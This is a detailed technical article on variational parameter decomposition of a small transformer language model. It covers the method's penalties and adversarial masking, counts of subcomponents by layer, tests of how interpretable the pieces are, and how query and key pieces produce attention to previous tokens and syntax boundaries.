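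The importance penalty adds up gᵖ, where g is a subcomponent's causal importance and the exponent p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, ten scores of 0.1 add a tenth as much to the penalty as one score of 1, so early in training the predictor can give many subcomponents low scores with little penalty. At p = 0.4, the same ten scores add about four times as much as the single score of 1, so late in training, pushing small scores to zero and relying on fewer subcomponents lowers the penalty.

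The frequency penalty works against subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. If s is the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over a whole batch, the importance and frequency penalties together are proportional to

s + ½ s log₂(1 + s).

A subcomponent with a score of 1 at 1,000 positions then incurs a penalty of 5,984. Two subcomponents that split those positions evenly incur a total penalty of 5,484, about 8 percent less. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by arguing that errors in a frequently used piece do damage in more places, so it takes more bits to specify the piece accurately enough. But they say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error.

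They also corrected a fault in SPD that had affected the number of pieces. SPD let causal importances drop slightly below zero, so some masks were negative. When the importance penalty was too strong, subcomponents split unnecessarily. Most of this splitting disappeared once they ruled out negative masks.

### Why random masks weren't enough

SPD's random masks worked on many toy models, but Bushnaq and colleagues found problems when using them on language models. If they trained without adversarial masks, a later search could find permitted masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

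A calculation shows how random tests can miss something so large. Suppose 10,000 unneeded subcomponents each change the score of some next token by one unit, half raising it and half lowering it. With all of them on, the changes cancel. Random masks typically shift the score by about 29 units, but masks that keep every increase and remove every decrease raise it by 5,000.

The same calculation suggests that a search for the worst masks can be too strict. In a network with superposition, circuits that a text doesn't use still add a little noise to the output. The noise from different circuits mostly cancels, so it's reasonable to call those circuits unneeded. An unrestricted search could still keep only the noise that points one way. Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalise a decomposition only for faults that one choice of masks would expose on many texts. Someone who removed a model's knowledge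 of biology, for example, would apply the same edit to every input, and that edit is very unlikely to line up with the noise on an unrelated text.

They therefore share the adversarial choices across all the passages in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. In the mask formula m = g + (1 − g)r, each subcomponent has one value of r for the whole batch, and gradient ascent adjusts that value from a fresh start.

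A fresh search at every training step would take too much compute, so VPD stores a separate r for each subcomponent at each of the 64 × 512 positions in a batch. It carries these values from step to step and updates them three times per step. Because the passages change at each step, the values have little chance to adapt to the noise on any one passage. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that this shortcut is "not principled", because the decomposition might learn to keep the search stuck at harmless values of r. The fresh search in evaluation is meant to detect this.

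### The counts, layer by layer

Each layer had room for 9,728 subcomponents.

| Layer | Alive | Active per position | Active as a share of alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

Each subcomponent takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to describe, depending on the matrix. The 205 active subcomponents therefore take 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, or 1 to 3 percent of the 28 million weights they came from. However, the model predicts less well when it runs on only these subcomponents.

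The count of 9,972 depends on the threshold used. It includes every subcomponent whose average causal importance is above one in a million. In another experiment that included the same decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues counted subcomponents that activate at least once per million tokens and got between 6,500 and 7,000. The second count should be at least as large as the first, because no score can exceed 1, so a subcomponent with an average above one in a million must be active at least once per million tokens. The second count probably ignored very small scores, as some of the group's other tests do. They note that many tiny scores mean nothing, and recommend plotting the average importances and looking for the sharp drop that usually separates live subcomponents from dead ones. The total changes little when VPD is allowed more subcomponents, but "several thousand" is a safer description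 than the exact figure.

A dead subcomponent can still contain weights. In layer 1, only 15 of the 512 subcomponents allowed for the query matrix are alive. Fifteen rank-one pieces add up to a matrix of rank 15 at most, but a trained 768-by-768 matrix normally has a far higher rank. The rest of the matrix must therefore be in the dead subcomponents and the remainder. If the scores are right, 15 read directions are enough for everything the six heads' queries contribute to the output on ordinary text.

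### The low count in layer 1

Layer 1 has only 848 live subcomponents, less than half as many as any other layer. Of these, 386 are in the four attention matrices (15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output), and the other 462 are in the MLP.

Layer 1 could still be important, because the count doesn't measure how much each piece affects the output. A single piece could do something that every later layer depends on. One query subcomponent in this layer is needed at 96.7 percent of positions, and one key subcomponent at 99.8 percent. A better test of the layer's importance would be to remove it entirely and measure how much worse the model gets.

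A few general jobs that come up all the time can't explain layer 1's low count. If layer 1 did only such jobs, its subcomponents should be in use more often than those of other layers, but on average each is needed at 2.2 percent of positions, slightly less than in layers 2 and 3.

Training may also have merged mechanisms in layer 1 that it kept separate in other layers. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that a frequency penalty that is too weak produces fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated uses. All four layers had the same penalty, but the right strength may differ between layers. This decomposition found fewer separately removable pieces in layer 1, but we can't tell from the counts whether the layer has fewer mechanisms.

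### Pieces and mechanisms

Even a reliable count of subcomponents wouldn't be a count of mechanisms. VPD distinguishes mechanisms by which texts need them, so it has trouble with those that are always in use. In the two-by-two example from the first section, W = 2e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, suppose neither coordinate of the input is ever zero. Both pieces are then always needed, but so are any other two rank-one pieces that add up to W. The penalties are also the same, so training doesn't favour the natural pair.

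A reader raised this problem under the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues, pointing out that the circuits most worth understanding may be useful on many tokens. Someone who is apparently a member of the group agreed that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model used them all at every position. They added that the difficulty shrinks quickly once the circuits aren't always in use, and that in theory VPD can separate any two that aren't perfectly correlated.

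Counting subcomponents can also overstate the number of mechanisms, because one mechanism may need several. The group's procedure for combining them starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs so as to reduce

Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂k + αrᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is needed, rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it, and α is a setting. The logarithm is the cost of naming one group out of k, and the other term is the cost of describing its contents. With about 10,000 groups, merging two subcomponents that the model always needs together saves roughly 13 bits each time it uses them. If it never needs them together, merging only adds to the cost, because every use of one now includes a description of the other.

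This procedure compares causal importances only at the same position, so it would not group a query piece at one token with a key piece at an earlier token if the two always work together but are never needed at the same position. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared other ways of measuring which pieces belong together. A measure based on how often pieces are needed together did better on the toy models than one based on output gradients, contrary to his prediction, and he kept the simpler measure for the 67-million-parameter model too.

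### The network that scores the pieces

The 400 million parameters mentioned in the first section cover only the eight transformer layers of the network that predicts causal importance. Before those layers, one matrix projects the 27,648 activations at each position down to a vector of 2,048. After them, another turns each vector into 38,912 scores. The full size follows from the published dimensions (this is arithmetic, and leaves out small terms such as biases):

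| Part of the predictor | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Input projection, 27,648 × 2,048 | 57 million |
| Eight transformer layers | 403 million |
| Output projection, 2,048 × 38,912 | 80 million |
| Total | 539 million |

The total is eight times the size of the whole target model and 19 times the size of the part that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

The predictor is given later text, which the target model can't use, because whether the model needs a key or value piece at the word "it" depends on whether some later position attends to that word.

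The way VPD uses the scores partly answers the objection that the difficult part of the explanation has moved into this network. The predictor adds nothing to the target model's activations, and its scores only set lower limits on the masks. If every r is 1, every mask is 1 and the scores have no effect. On the input (1,0), the two cancelling pieces from the first section, B and C, add (0,1) and (0,−1) to the output. If a predictor gave B a score of 1 and C a score of 0, causal-importance masking would keep B and remove C, so the second coordinate would be 1 instead of the original model's 0. But a test that may also leave C switched on gives varying results, and at least some of them must be wrong, so the reconstruction penalties discourage such scores. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid training on causal-importance masking for the same reason. They say it would make almost perfect reconstruction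 easy without capturing any more of the model's computation.

So the predictor can't easily take over the model's work, as long as the masks tested are damaging enough to reveal it. But this doesn't explain the scores. A description such as "needed after an opening bracket" summarises the predictor's output, and where the summary fails, the exact rule is hidden in the predictor's weights. One can still check any particular score without the predictor, by removing the subcomponent and observing the output, but one can't yet replace the predictor with a short set of rules for when each subcomponent matters.

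The scores are also closer to all-or-nothing than the pieces' actual importance is. Some pieces affect the output a lot and others only slightly, so the number that count as needed depends on how much error one accepts, and 205 is the count at one level of error. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training a future predictor to give a range of cut-offs, which would produce lists of pieces ranging from short and rough to long and accurate.

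### Other models

Before decomposing the 67-million-parameter model, the group had developed the adversarial training partly on an earlier language model trained on SimpleStories, a collection of short, simply written stories. They also report decomposing a two-layer model with the same kind of architecture on this dataset. Its pieces and attribution graphs were cleaner, which they say comes with a much narrower range of text. As with the larger model, allowing more subcomponents did not increase the number in use.

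Bushnaq and colleagues said that parameter decomposition was now "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao and colleagues' 2026 work is relevant to this claim.

Cao and colleagues decomposed GPT-2 Small into 6,144 pieces per matrix, or 442,368 in total. They fixed the average number of active pieces at 32 per matrix, or about 2,300 per position across the model. VPD's 205 averages between eight and nine per matrix. This difference doesn't show that GPT-2 Small needs more pieces, because Cao and colleagues chose both the total and the average number of active pieces in advance. VPD's counts depend on the strength of its penalties, but nobody sets them directly.

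Cao and colleagues also trained VPD themselves, on one matrix in each of three models. They then asked another language model to pick the odd one out of five text excerpts. Four excerpts activated the same piece, and the fifth activated a different one. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The judge was right 37 percent of the time for GPT-2 Small, 20 percent for Gemma-2-2B and 22 percent for Qwen-3-8B. For the two larger models, it could find almost no common theme in the text that activated a piece.

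This is a poor result for VPD, but it comes from a group with a competing method, and the settings may not have suited the larger models. Cao and colleagues used the same VPD penalty weights and learning rate for all three models, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues say the importance penalty and the learning rates usually need the most tuning for each new model. Cao and colleagues also found that VPD's sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong, but they say their conclusions held when they tried a version that adjusted it automatically. Their results suggest VPD doesn't transfer to larger models with little adjustment. They don't show how many pieces a larger model would break into, since each run covered only one matrix.

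## Which pieces could be interpreted, and how was that tested?

When Cao and colleagues ran VPD on single matrices of two larger models, their judge found almost no common theme in what each piece responded to. Bushnaq and colleagues, however, call the pieces of their own four-layer model "highly interpretable", based on examples they read themselves and an odd-one-out test like Cao and colleagues'. Both the examples and the test start from texts on which a piece is "active", a term that can mean two things.

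### Two meanings of "active"

Causal importance estimates whether the model needs a piece, while subcomponent activation measures how strongly the piece responds to its input. For a piece uvᵀ and an incoming vector x, the activation is

a = ‖u‖ (v·x),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. Doubling u and halving v gives the same piece but halves v·x, and multiplying by ‖u‖ corrects for this. Apart from its sign, a is the length of the vector that the piece writes.

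The piece 1.attn.q:308 can have a high activation without being causally important. Its name gives the layer (counting from 0), the part of the layer, the matrix (q for query) and the piece's number. It has a high activation on most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remain", but is usually causally important only when the verb follows "it", "there", "here" or a related word. For example, it is causally important on "is" in "There is a theorem" but not in "the challenge is enormous", despite its high activation on "is" in the second phrase.

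This is because a query changes the output only if there is a matching key, which "There" supplies and "the challenge" does not. Activation alone would suggest that this piece detects linking verbs. Causal importance gives a narrower description that is closer to what the piece does for the model.

### A sample of pieces

The table lists some of the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues describe. In the MLP, "up" is the matrix that expands the vector and "down" is the one that reduces it again. A piece "fires" where it is active, usually in both senses of "active".

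| Piece | Matrix | What it fires on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.attn.v:42 | Value | Coordinating conjunctions: "and", "or", "but", "&" |
| 1.attn.v:178 | Value | Position in time and, less often, space: "December", "2002", "South", "far" |
| 1.attn.k:290 | Key | Only newlines and the marker that ends a document |
| 1.attn.k:119 | Key | Punctuation, brackets, newlines and some connecting words |
| 1.attn.o:983 | Output | Titles and introductions, particularly of scientific papers |
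| 1.attn.o:899 | Output | Text after an angle bracket that is still open, or after a backslash |
| 2.mlp.up:401 | MLP up | Mainly verbs |
| 2.mlp.down:2359 | MLP down | The first character of an emoticon |
| 1.attn.q:149, 1.attn.q:497 | Query | Tokens just after the first token of a passage |
| 1.attn.k:315, 1.attn.k:357, 1.attn.k:121 | Key | The first few tokens of a passage, with some exceptions |

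Some of these pieces respond almost entirely to the current token, while others also depend on context. For example, in "I'd like to do something like this", the verb piece, 2.mlp.up:401, has an activation of 19.1 on the first "like" and 12.7 on "do", with a causal importance of 1 on both. On the second "like", which isn't a verb, its activation is only 2.9 and its causal importance is 0.

The emoticon piece is one of six in the same matrix that fire on characters such as ":" or "=" when they begin an emoticon, but hardly at all on those characters elsewhere. The group later edited one of the six to change which emoticons the model predicts. The group doesn't say how the six differ. Each may handle a different kind of emoticon, or all six may work together on the same task.

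How a piece is best described also depends on which matrix it belongs to. A value piece acts at the position that information comes from, so 1.attn.v:42 fires on "and" itself. An output piece acts where the information arrives, so 1.attn.o:899 can fire throughout a bracketed expression. Output pieces are harder to interpret from single tokens because the cause of the firing may be several words back.

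These examples appear in the paper largely because they were easy to describe. Bushnaq and colleagues list the roles of 13 of the 386 live pieces in the attention part of layer 1. They let readers browse the pieces in an online version, but don't report what share they could interpret.

Their study of how the model closes an angle bracket gives a less selective sample, because a pruning procedure chose the pieces that the group then tried to interpret. The procedure kept eight value pieces from layer 1 at the opening bracket, and the group could describe all eight, though some of the descriptions are loose. One piece, 1.attn.v:504, fires on opening brackets in general, on some semicolons in technical text, and on a few closing brackets. Another, 1.attn.v:474, fires on angle brackets and also on the colon after "A" in question-and-answer text. The procedure also kept five pieces from the output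 matrix of the same layer, and the group could not interpret one of them.

### Mixed and unexplained pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain one piece, 1.attn.o:362. It fires on short stretches of text in succession, as if each stretch had an opening and a closing delimiter. They looked for these delimiters but could not identify them. The piece may track a real boundary that people don't notice, or it may mix several kinds of boundary.

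The group could recognise what the piece 0.mlp.down:3473 fires on, but the contexts have no obvious connection. It responds to female names and other text about women, and helps the model predict "her" after "The princess lost". It also fires in other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. Researchers call a unit like this polysemantic. Parameter decomposition is supposed to separate unrelated jobs, so this piece is evidence against it by the method's own standard, unless the two kinds of text share a property that nobody has spotted.

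One known reason a piece can have two jobs is that its activation can be positive or negative. The piece writes in the direction u when the input points along v, and in the direction −u when the input points opposite to v. A piece in an MLP's up matrix writes to the neurons, whose nonlinear function lets positive values through and shrinks large negative ones to almost nothing. Writing u therefore mainly switches on the neurons where u has positive entries, while writing −u mainly switches on those where u has negative entries. The same piece can then drive two separate sets of neurons, which need not do related work.

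The frequency penalty was meant to discourage such two-sided pieces, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't report how many remained. They also don't say whether 0.mlp.down:3473 has activations of opposite sign on names and scientific text, which would be easy to check.

The overall sign of a piece's activations is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both u and v leaves the piece unchanged but flips the sign of every activation. Only a difference in sign between two inputs is meaningful. The emoticon piece 2.mlp.down:2359, for example, has a negative activation where it fires, but this doesn't in itself indicate a problem.

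### Labels written by a language model

Nobody could read thousands of pieces by hand, so the group had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a language model from Google, label the 10,000 that fired most often. For each piece it received:

- the matrix the piece belongs to and how often it fires;
- tables of the tokens on which it tends to fire, and of the tokens that the model tends to predict there;
- up to 30 random excerpts in which its causal importance passes 0.1, each with up to 20 tokens of context on either side;
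- the causal importance and activation at each firing position.

The instructions told the labeller to give most weight to causal importance, and warned that positive and negative activations might correspond to two distinct roles. The labeller had to return an eight-word label and a brief explanation of its reasoning.

When Bushnaq and colleagues examined particular pieces more closely, they found several labels that were incomplete or slightly wrong. The labels for 1.attn.q:149 and 1.attn.q:497 omit that these pieces fire near the start of a passage. The prompt, as they describe it, doesn't include a token's position, so the labeller's only clue was that the excerpts have almost no text before the firing token.

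The label for 2.mlp.down:773 leaves out that the piece is causally important when the model is about to predict an object pronoun. The table of predicted tokens should have helped here, but the piece also does other things, and eight words may not have been enough to cover them all. A third label, for 3.attn.v:120, apparently ties the piece to mathematics written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The piece also fires slightly on words outside the formulas, such as "Appendix", "proof" and "Newton". If its causal importance on those words is below 0.1, the labeller was not given those cases.

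The group came across these errors while studying other things. They didn't check a random sample of labels, so the error rate is unknown. One could estimate it by giving a second model only the label and asking it to predict where the piece fires on new text.

The labels for the rarest pieces deserve particular caution. By the group's lower count, 6,500 to 7,000 pieces are live, meaning they fire at least once per million tokens. If that count applies here, at least 3,000 of the 10,000 labelled pieces fire less often than that, and finding 30 separate examples of one would take more than 30 million tokens. The group says that the top 10,000 includes every piece that fires often enough to give an informative sample, but it may also include pieces that don't.

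### Finding the odd one out

Intruder detection doesn't use written labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a version for the learned directions, or latents, of a sparse autoencoder. As in Cao and colleagues' test, a language model judge tries to pick the intruder from five excerpts, so chance is 20 percent. Four of the excerpts activate the latent, and the tokens that activate it are highlighted. The intruder doesn't activate it but has about as many highlights, on random tokens, so the judge can't identify it by counting highlights. The latent's score is the share of trials the judge gets right.

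Bushnaq and colleagues adapted the test to VPD by choosing excerpts according to causal importance instead of activation strength. They matched the intruders to the genuine examples by how densely the piece or latent was active. They then ran the test on two kinds of transcoder trained on the same four-layer model. A per-layer transcoder replaces a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained both kinds layerwise, to match the MLP outputs, and also end to end, to match the model's final predictions.

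They present the mean scores in a bar chart and state none of the values in the text. What they do state is how the methods compare:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| VPD, counting only causal importances above 0.1, against VPD without this threshold | "Drastically" better with the threshold |
| VPD with the threshold, against transcoders trained layerwise | Competitive |
| VPD, against transcoders trained end to end | VPD more coherent |

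End-to-end transcoders are the closer match to VPD in training, because both learn from the model's final predictions. Researchers usually train transcoders layerwise, though, so the middle row matters more to someone choosing a method. For that row, Bushnaq and colleagues claim only "comparable interpretability". That is a good result for VPD, which also covers attention matrices that these transcoders leave out. But the result is relative, so a piece could be about as coherent as a transcoder latent and still be hard to understand.

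A mean can also hide large differences between pieces. It would be 60 percent if the judge were right 60 percent of the time on every piece, but also if the judge were always right on half of them and could only guess on the rest. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, scores each latent separately and counts it as interpretable only if the judge finds the intruder at least half the time. Under a weaker test, which requires only that the judge do significantly better than chance, 61 of the study's 141 latents counted as interpretable. A similar count for VPD would measure how many pieces are coherent better than the mean does.

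### The case for the threshold

Much of VPD's good result depends on leaving out causal importances below 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such small scores are noise, because dropping them barely affects the model's predictions. When they ran the model with every piece that scored above zero at full strength and all the others off, the cross-entropy loss was 2.94. Keeping only the pieces that scored above 0.1 raised it to 2.95. The original model's loss is 2.71.

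This is fairly strong evidence because it compares keeping the low-scoring pieces at full strength with removing them completely. It also supports this particular threshold. Raising it to 0.5 gives a loss of 3.02, so some pieces with scores between 0.1 and 0.5 matter.

But an average over all text can hide rare effects. A rise of 0.01 nats in the average loss could come from a tiny increase everywhere, or from an increase of a full nat at one position in a hundred, where the true next token would get only about 37 percent of its previous probability. Better predictions at some positions might also cancel out worse ones at others. One could separate these cases by looking at the positions where removing the low-scoring pieces changes the prediction most, and testing whether the pieces involved fire coherently there.

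The transcoders in the comparison keep only the strongest activations in each batch, so filtering out VPD's weak activations seems fair too. However, the chart varies the threshold only for VPD. Some of the transcoders' remaining weak activations may also be noise, and a similar cut might raise their scores.

The threshold excludes low causal importance scores from the better intruder result, but the average of 205 active pieces per position counts every score above zero. Without the threshold, the judge found the pieces much less coherent. So the better result applies to pieces only where they matter at least moderately, and some of the pieces counted as active at any position may fit no clear pattern.

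### From triggers to computations

Intruder detection measures whether the texts that trigger a piece have something in common. It doesn't test what vector the piece writes or how later layers use that vector. We can know that 1.attn.v:42 fires on "and" and "or" without knowing what information it passes on from those words or how that changes the model's predictions. If two pieces fired on the same conjunctions but wrote in unrelated directions, both could still get perfect scores.

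The test can also give low scores to pieces with simple jobs. A piece that fires near the start of every passage may have excerpts with no shared subject or wording, and the judge may miss what they have in common, as the labeller did. Pieces that are almost always on are even harder to identify, because four excerpts that trigger one could be about anything. Similarly, hardly any latents in a high-frequency band were clearly interpretable in the Boltz-1 study. Scores therefore depend partly on how often the sampled pieces fire, which makes methods harder to compare.

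Polysemantic pieces tend to score lower, as they should. If half of a piece's firings came from female names and half from scientific text, four random excerpts would all be the same kind only one time in eight. In the other trials, the judge would have to find the intruder among excerpts that were already mixed.

For some pieces, a description of the triggers would leave out nearly everything of interest. Removing 3.attn.o:806 essentially destroys the model's ability to close the angle bracket. The piece strongly influences many later pieces, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that it helps set the typical size of the activations. They don't think it carries information about brackets. They formed this view by removing the piece and tracing the effects on the rest of the network, and intruder detection doesn't examine those effects.

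## How do the pieces account for attention?

Attention scores come from simple multiplications, so researchers can calculate how much each pair of pieces adds to a score. This lets them work out what a piece does in attention, as well as what triggers it. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for layer 1, the second of four layers in their 67-million-parameter model. They studied three behaviours: attention to the previous token, attention to the last punctuation mark or line break, and attention from linking verbs to words such as "it" and "there".

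### Splitting the attention score

An attention head computes one score for each pair of positions. Let x be the vector that enters the attention layer at the later position, and y the vector at the earlier one. Apart from a constant scale factor, the score is the inner product of the query W_Qʰx and the key W_Kʰy, where W_Qʰ and W_Kʰ are the head's parts of the query and key matrices. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores for the available positions and divides each result by their total, which gives shares of attention that add up to 1.

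The score also depends on how far apart the two tokens are. The model uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which treats the 128 numbers in a head's query or key as 64 points in a plane and rotates each point by an angle that grows with the token's position. In the inner product, only the difference between the two tokens' angles matters. If τ is the distance between the tokens (the "offset") and R_τ is the matching rotation, then

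score = (W_Qʰx) · R_τ(W_Kʰy).

We can now replace the two matrices with their pieces. Write query piece i as uᵢvᵢᵀ and key piece j as pⱼwⱼᵀ. The read directions vᵢ and wⱼ are the same for every head, because all six heads take in the same vector. The write directions uᵢ and pⱼ have 768 numbers each, 128 per head, and uᵢʰ and pⱼʰ are the parts that belong to head h. The query is then the sum of (vᵢ·x)uᵢʰ over all query pieces, the key is the sum of (wⱼ·y)pⱼʰ over all key pieces, and multiplying out gives

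score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢ·x) × (uᵢʰ · R_τpⱼʰ) × (wⱼ·y).

Each term pairs one query piece with one key piece. The first and last factors measure how strongly each piece responds to its token, and the middle factor depends only on the weights and the offset. If either piece does not respond, the pair adds nothing to the score.

The sum is exact only if it includes the dead pieces and the remainder. Layer 1 has 15 live query pieces and 48 live key pieces, so each head has 720 live pairs. Leaving out the other terms does not change the attention pattern if, for example, they add the same amount to the score of every earlier position, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Bushnaq and colleagues give no figure for how closely the live pairs alone reproduce the attention patterns.

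### Two measures of interaction

The "static interaction strength" describes a pair without reference to a particular text. It is the middle factor with two corrections:

static strength = sᵢ sⱼ ‖vᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖ (uᵢʰ · R_τpⱼʰ).

The lengths ‖vᵢ‖ and ‖wⱼ‖ correct for the arbitrary scale of a piece's read and write directions. The signs sᵢ and sⱼ, each +1 or −1, correct for the directions' arbitrary sign. Each piece's sign is that of its average activation at the positions where the piece is needed. Bushnaq and colleagues say they "cheat slightly" by taking this one fact from data. A two-sided piece has positive activations on some texts and negative activations on others, so its sign is right only some of the time.

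The "data-dependent interaction strength" is the amount that pieces i and j add to one head's score for two particular tokens in a text. It equals the whole term, (vᵢ·x) × (uᵢʰ · R_τpⱼʰ) × (wⱼ·y).

In a hypothetical head, queries and keys have two numbers each, and RoPE rotates them by 30 degrees per token of distance. A query piece writes to (2,0) and a key piece writes to (3,0), both with read directions of length 1 and positive signs. Their static strength at a distance of τ tokens is 6 × cos(30° × τ). The query piece has a response of 1.5 at the current token, the key piece has a response of 0.5 at each of the three previous tokens, and the head can attend only to those three.

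| Tokens back | Static strength | Data-dependent strength | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 82% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2% |

The key piece responds equally to all three tokens, yet most of the attention goes to the nearest one. Without this pair, each token would get a third of the attention. A second key piece that writes to (0,−3) would have static strengths of 3.0, 5.2 and 6.0 with the same query piece, so it would favour the more distant tokens. One query piece can therefore contribute to both short-range and long-range attention, depending on which key piece it is paired with. A real head has 64 rotations at different speeds, so the strength can vary with distance in more complicated ways.

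To compare heads, Bushnaq and colleagues standardise the static strengths within each head by subtracting the mean over all pairs and offsets and dividing by the standard deviation. A negative value in their plots therefore means that a pair is below the head's average, not necessarily that it lowers the score. They justify the step by saying that softmax makes differences in scale between heads irrelevant, but this is true only of differences in the average. If two positions score 1 and 0, they get 73 and 27 percent of the attention, but if the scores double to 2 and 0, they get 88 and 12 percent. Because standardising hides such differences in scale, a pair can stand out in the plot for a head whose interactions are all weak and have little effect on attention.

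### Pieces that span several heads

A transformer can spread a computation across several attention heads, though researchers usually study heads one at a time. Most of the live query and key pieces in layer 1 have some weight in all six heads, and the value and output pieces look similarly spread out. Bushnaq and colleagues call this only weak evidence that the heads share computations. A write direction has entries for every head by default, so a piece will have some weight in each unless training removes it.

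The method also favours pieces that span heads. Suppose two heads have separate query mechanisms that read the same direction v, and the model always needs both. The separate pieces would be uvᵀ and u′vᵀ, where u has entries only for the first head and u′ only for the second. Their sum, (u + u′)vᵀ, is also a rank-one piece, and using one piece instead of two halves the penalty on causal importance. Training therefore tends to merge them, even if the heads use the signal for different purposes. A piece that spans heads shows only that the heads respond to the same signal in their input.

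### Attention to the previous token

Many language models have a "previous-token head", which gives most of its attention to the token just before the current one. In this model it is L1H1 (layer 1, head 1, both counted from 0), which gives the previous token about 60 percent of its attention on average. Several other heads in layer 1 also attend to the previous token a good deal.

The pieces most likely responsible are 1.attn.q:316 and 1.attn.k:329, or q:316 and k:329 for short. They have the largest weights of any query and key pieces in the layer and are needed more often than any others, at 96.7 and 99.8 percent of positions. Both have their largest weights in L1H1 and substantial weights in other heads. Their static interaction is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in L1H1 and several other heads. This is the pattern in the example above. Because both pieces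 are nearly always in use, the distance between the tokens can determine most of the difference in score.

Besides making these observations, Bushnaq and colleagues ran an ablation, removing query pieces and measuring how the average attention at each distance changed. Removing q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

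The ablation shows that q:316 is necessary for this attention, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pairing q:316 with k:329, because removing q:316 also removes its interactions with the other 47 live key pieces. A second test subtracted only the pair's contribution from the scores on individual prompts and recalculated the attention. Attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong. Together, the two tests are good evidence that this pair produces most of the layer's attention to recent tokens.

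The evidence that this is one mechanism spread over several heads is weaker. Each head could have its own previous-token mechanism and share only an input signal with the others. Training could then have merged these mechanisms into q:316 and k:329, and both tests would have given the same results. One could check by removing q:316 from one head at a time. If the heads do separate jobs, each removal should damage different predictions.

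The finding about the other query pieces concerns average attention. Most of these pieces matter at only a small share of positions, so they may still control attention where the model uses them.

Bushnaq and colleagues report how both tests changed the model's attention, but not how they changed its predictions. Removing q:316 disrupts attention to recent tokens, but we do not know how much worse it makes the model at predicting text, or on which texts.

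### Do the heads carry different information?

If several heads attend to the previous token, they might each copy different information from it, or they might all copy the same information as a safeguard against noise. A head's value and output matrices determine what it copies. Their product, W_OV, turns the vector at the earlier position into what the head adds at the later one. W_OV is 768 by 768 but has a rank of at most 128, so each head can read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream.

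Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far these parts overlap between heads. For reading they computed M = W_OVᵀW_OV for each head, and for writing M = W_OVW_OVᵀ. The similarity of two heads a and b is then

S = ⟨Mₐ, M_b⟩ / (‖Mₐ‖ ‖M_b‖),

where ⟨Mₐ, M_b⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. S is 1 if the two heads read from (or write to) the same directions in the same proportions, and 0 if the directions do not overlap at all. They also gave more weight to directions along which the model's activations vary more, since it matters little whether two heads agree about a direction that the model hardly uses.

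Even two random heads overlap a little. Without the weighting, the expected similarity for heads of this size is about 128/(768 + 128 + 1), or 0.143, and a simulation with 1,000 pairs of random matrices gave the same figure. There is no formula for the weighted version, so its baseline was also simulated.

The comparison leaves out L1H4, which showed little sign of attending to the previous token. The remaining heads' read similarities were close to the random baseline or slightly below it, and their write similarities were close to it or slightly above. L1H0 and L1H2 had about as much read similarity to L1H1 as expected by chance, and the other heads had much less. The unsplit W_OV matrices of L1H1 and L1H2 were more alike than expected by chance.

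Chance-level overlap is weak evidence that the heads carry different information. Bushnaq and colleagues say so in their text, although their heading refers to "non-overlapping subspaces". We would expect the same overlap from unrelated heads. It counts against the heads being copies of one another, but it doesn't show that they divide the work between them.

The measure also covers everything these heads do, not only their attention to the previous token. For a rarer behaviour, one can restrict the data to positions where the relevant key piece matters, but k:329 matters almost everywhere, so this would exclude almost nothing. About 40 percent of L1H1's attention goes to tokens other than the previous one, and the comparison can't distinguish what the head copies from those tokens from what it copies from the previous one.

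### Attention to the last syntax boundary

Some of that other attention also involves q:316. At longer distances, this query piece interacts most strongly with k:119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some connecting words. The model needs k:119 at 16 percent of positions. Since q:316 is nearly always in use, k:119 mostly determines whether the pair affects the score. Bushnaq and colleagues call this behaviour "previous syntax boundary movement" because it moves information forward from the last boundary in the text.

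Almost every head shows some interaction between the two pieces, but at different ranges.

| Head | Where the pair directs attention |
|---|---|
| L1H0, L1H5 | Boundaries a few tokens back |
| L1H1 | The current token, when it is itself a boundary |
| L1H2 | Very recent boundaries, and only slightly |
| L1H3 | Less clear; apparently certain boundaries, usually nearby |
| L1H4 | Boundaries many tokens back |

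On individual prompts, the pair adds noticeably to most heads' attention scores for full stops, commas and line breaks. L1H4 attends to these tokens even over long distances. Other heads attend to them only when they are recent, perhaps because other pairs give higher scores to other tokens. The same addition to a token's score can produce different attention in two heads, since softmax weighs that score against all the others.

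This evidence is observational. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report removing k:119 or subtracting this pair from the scores. Ablating q:316 doesn't isolate this pair's effect, because it also removes the previous-token pair. Removing k:119 alone would be a simple check. It should reduce attention to boundaries and leave attention to the previous token about the same when that token isn't a boundary.

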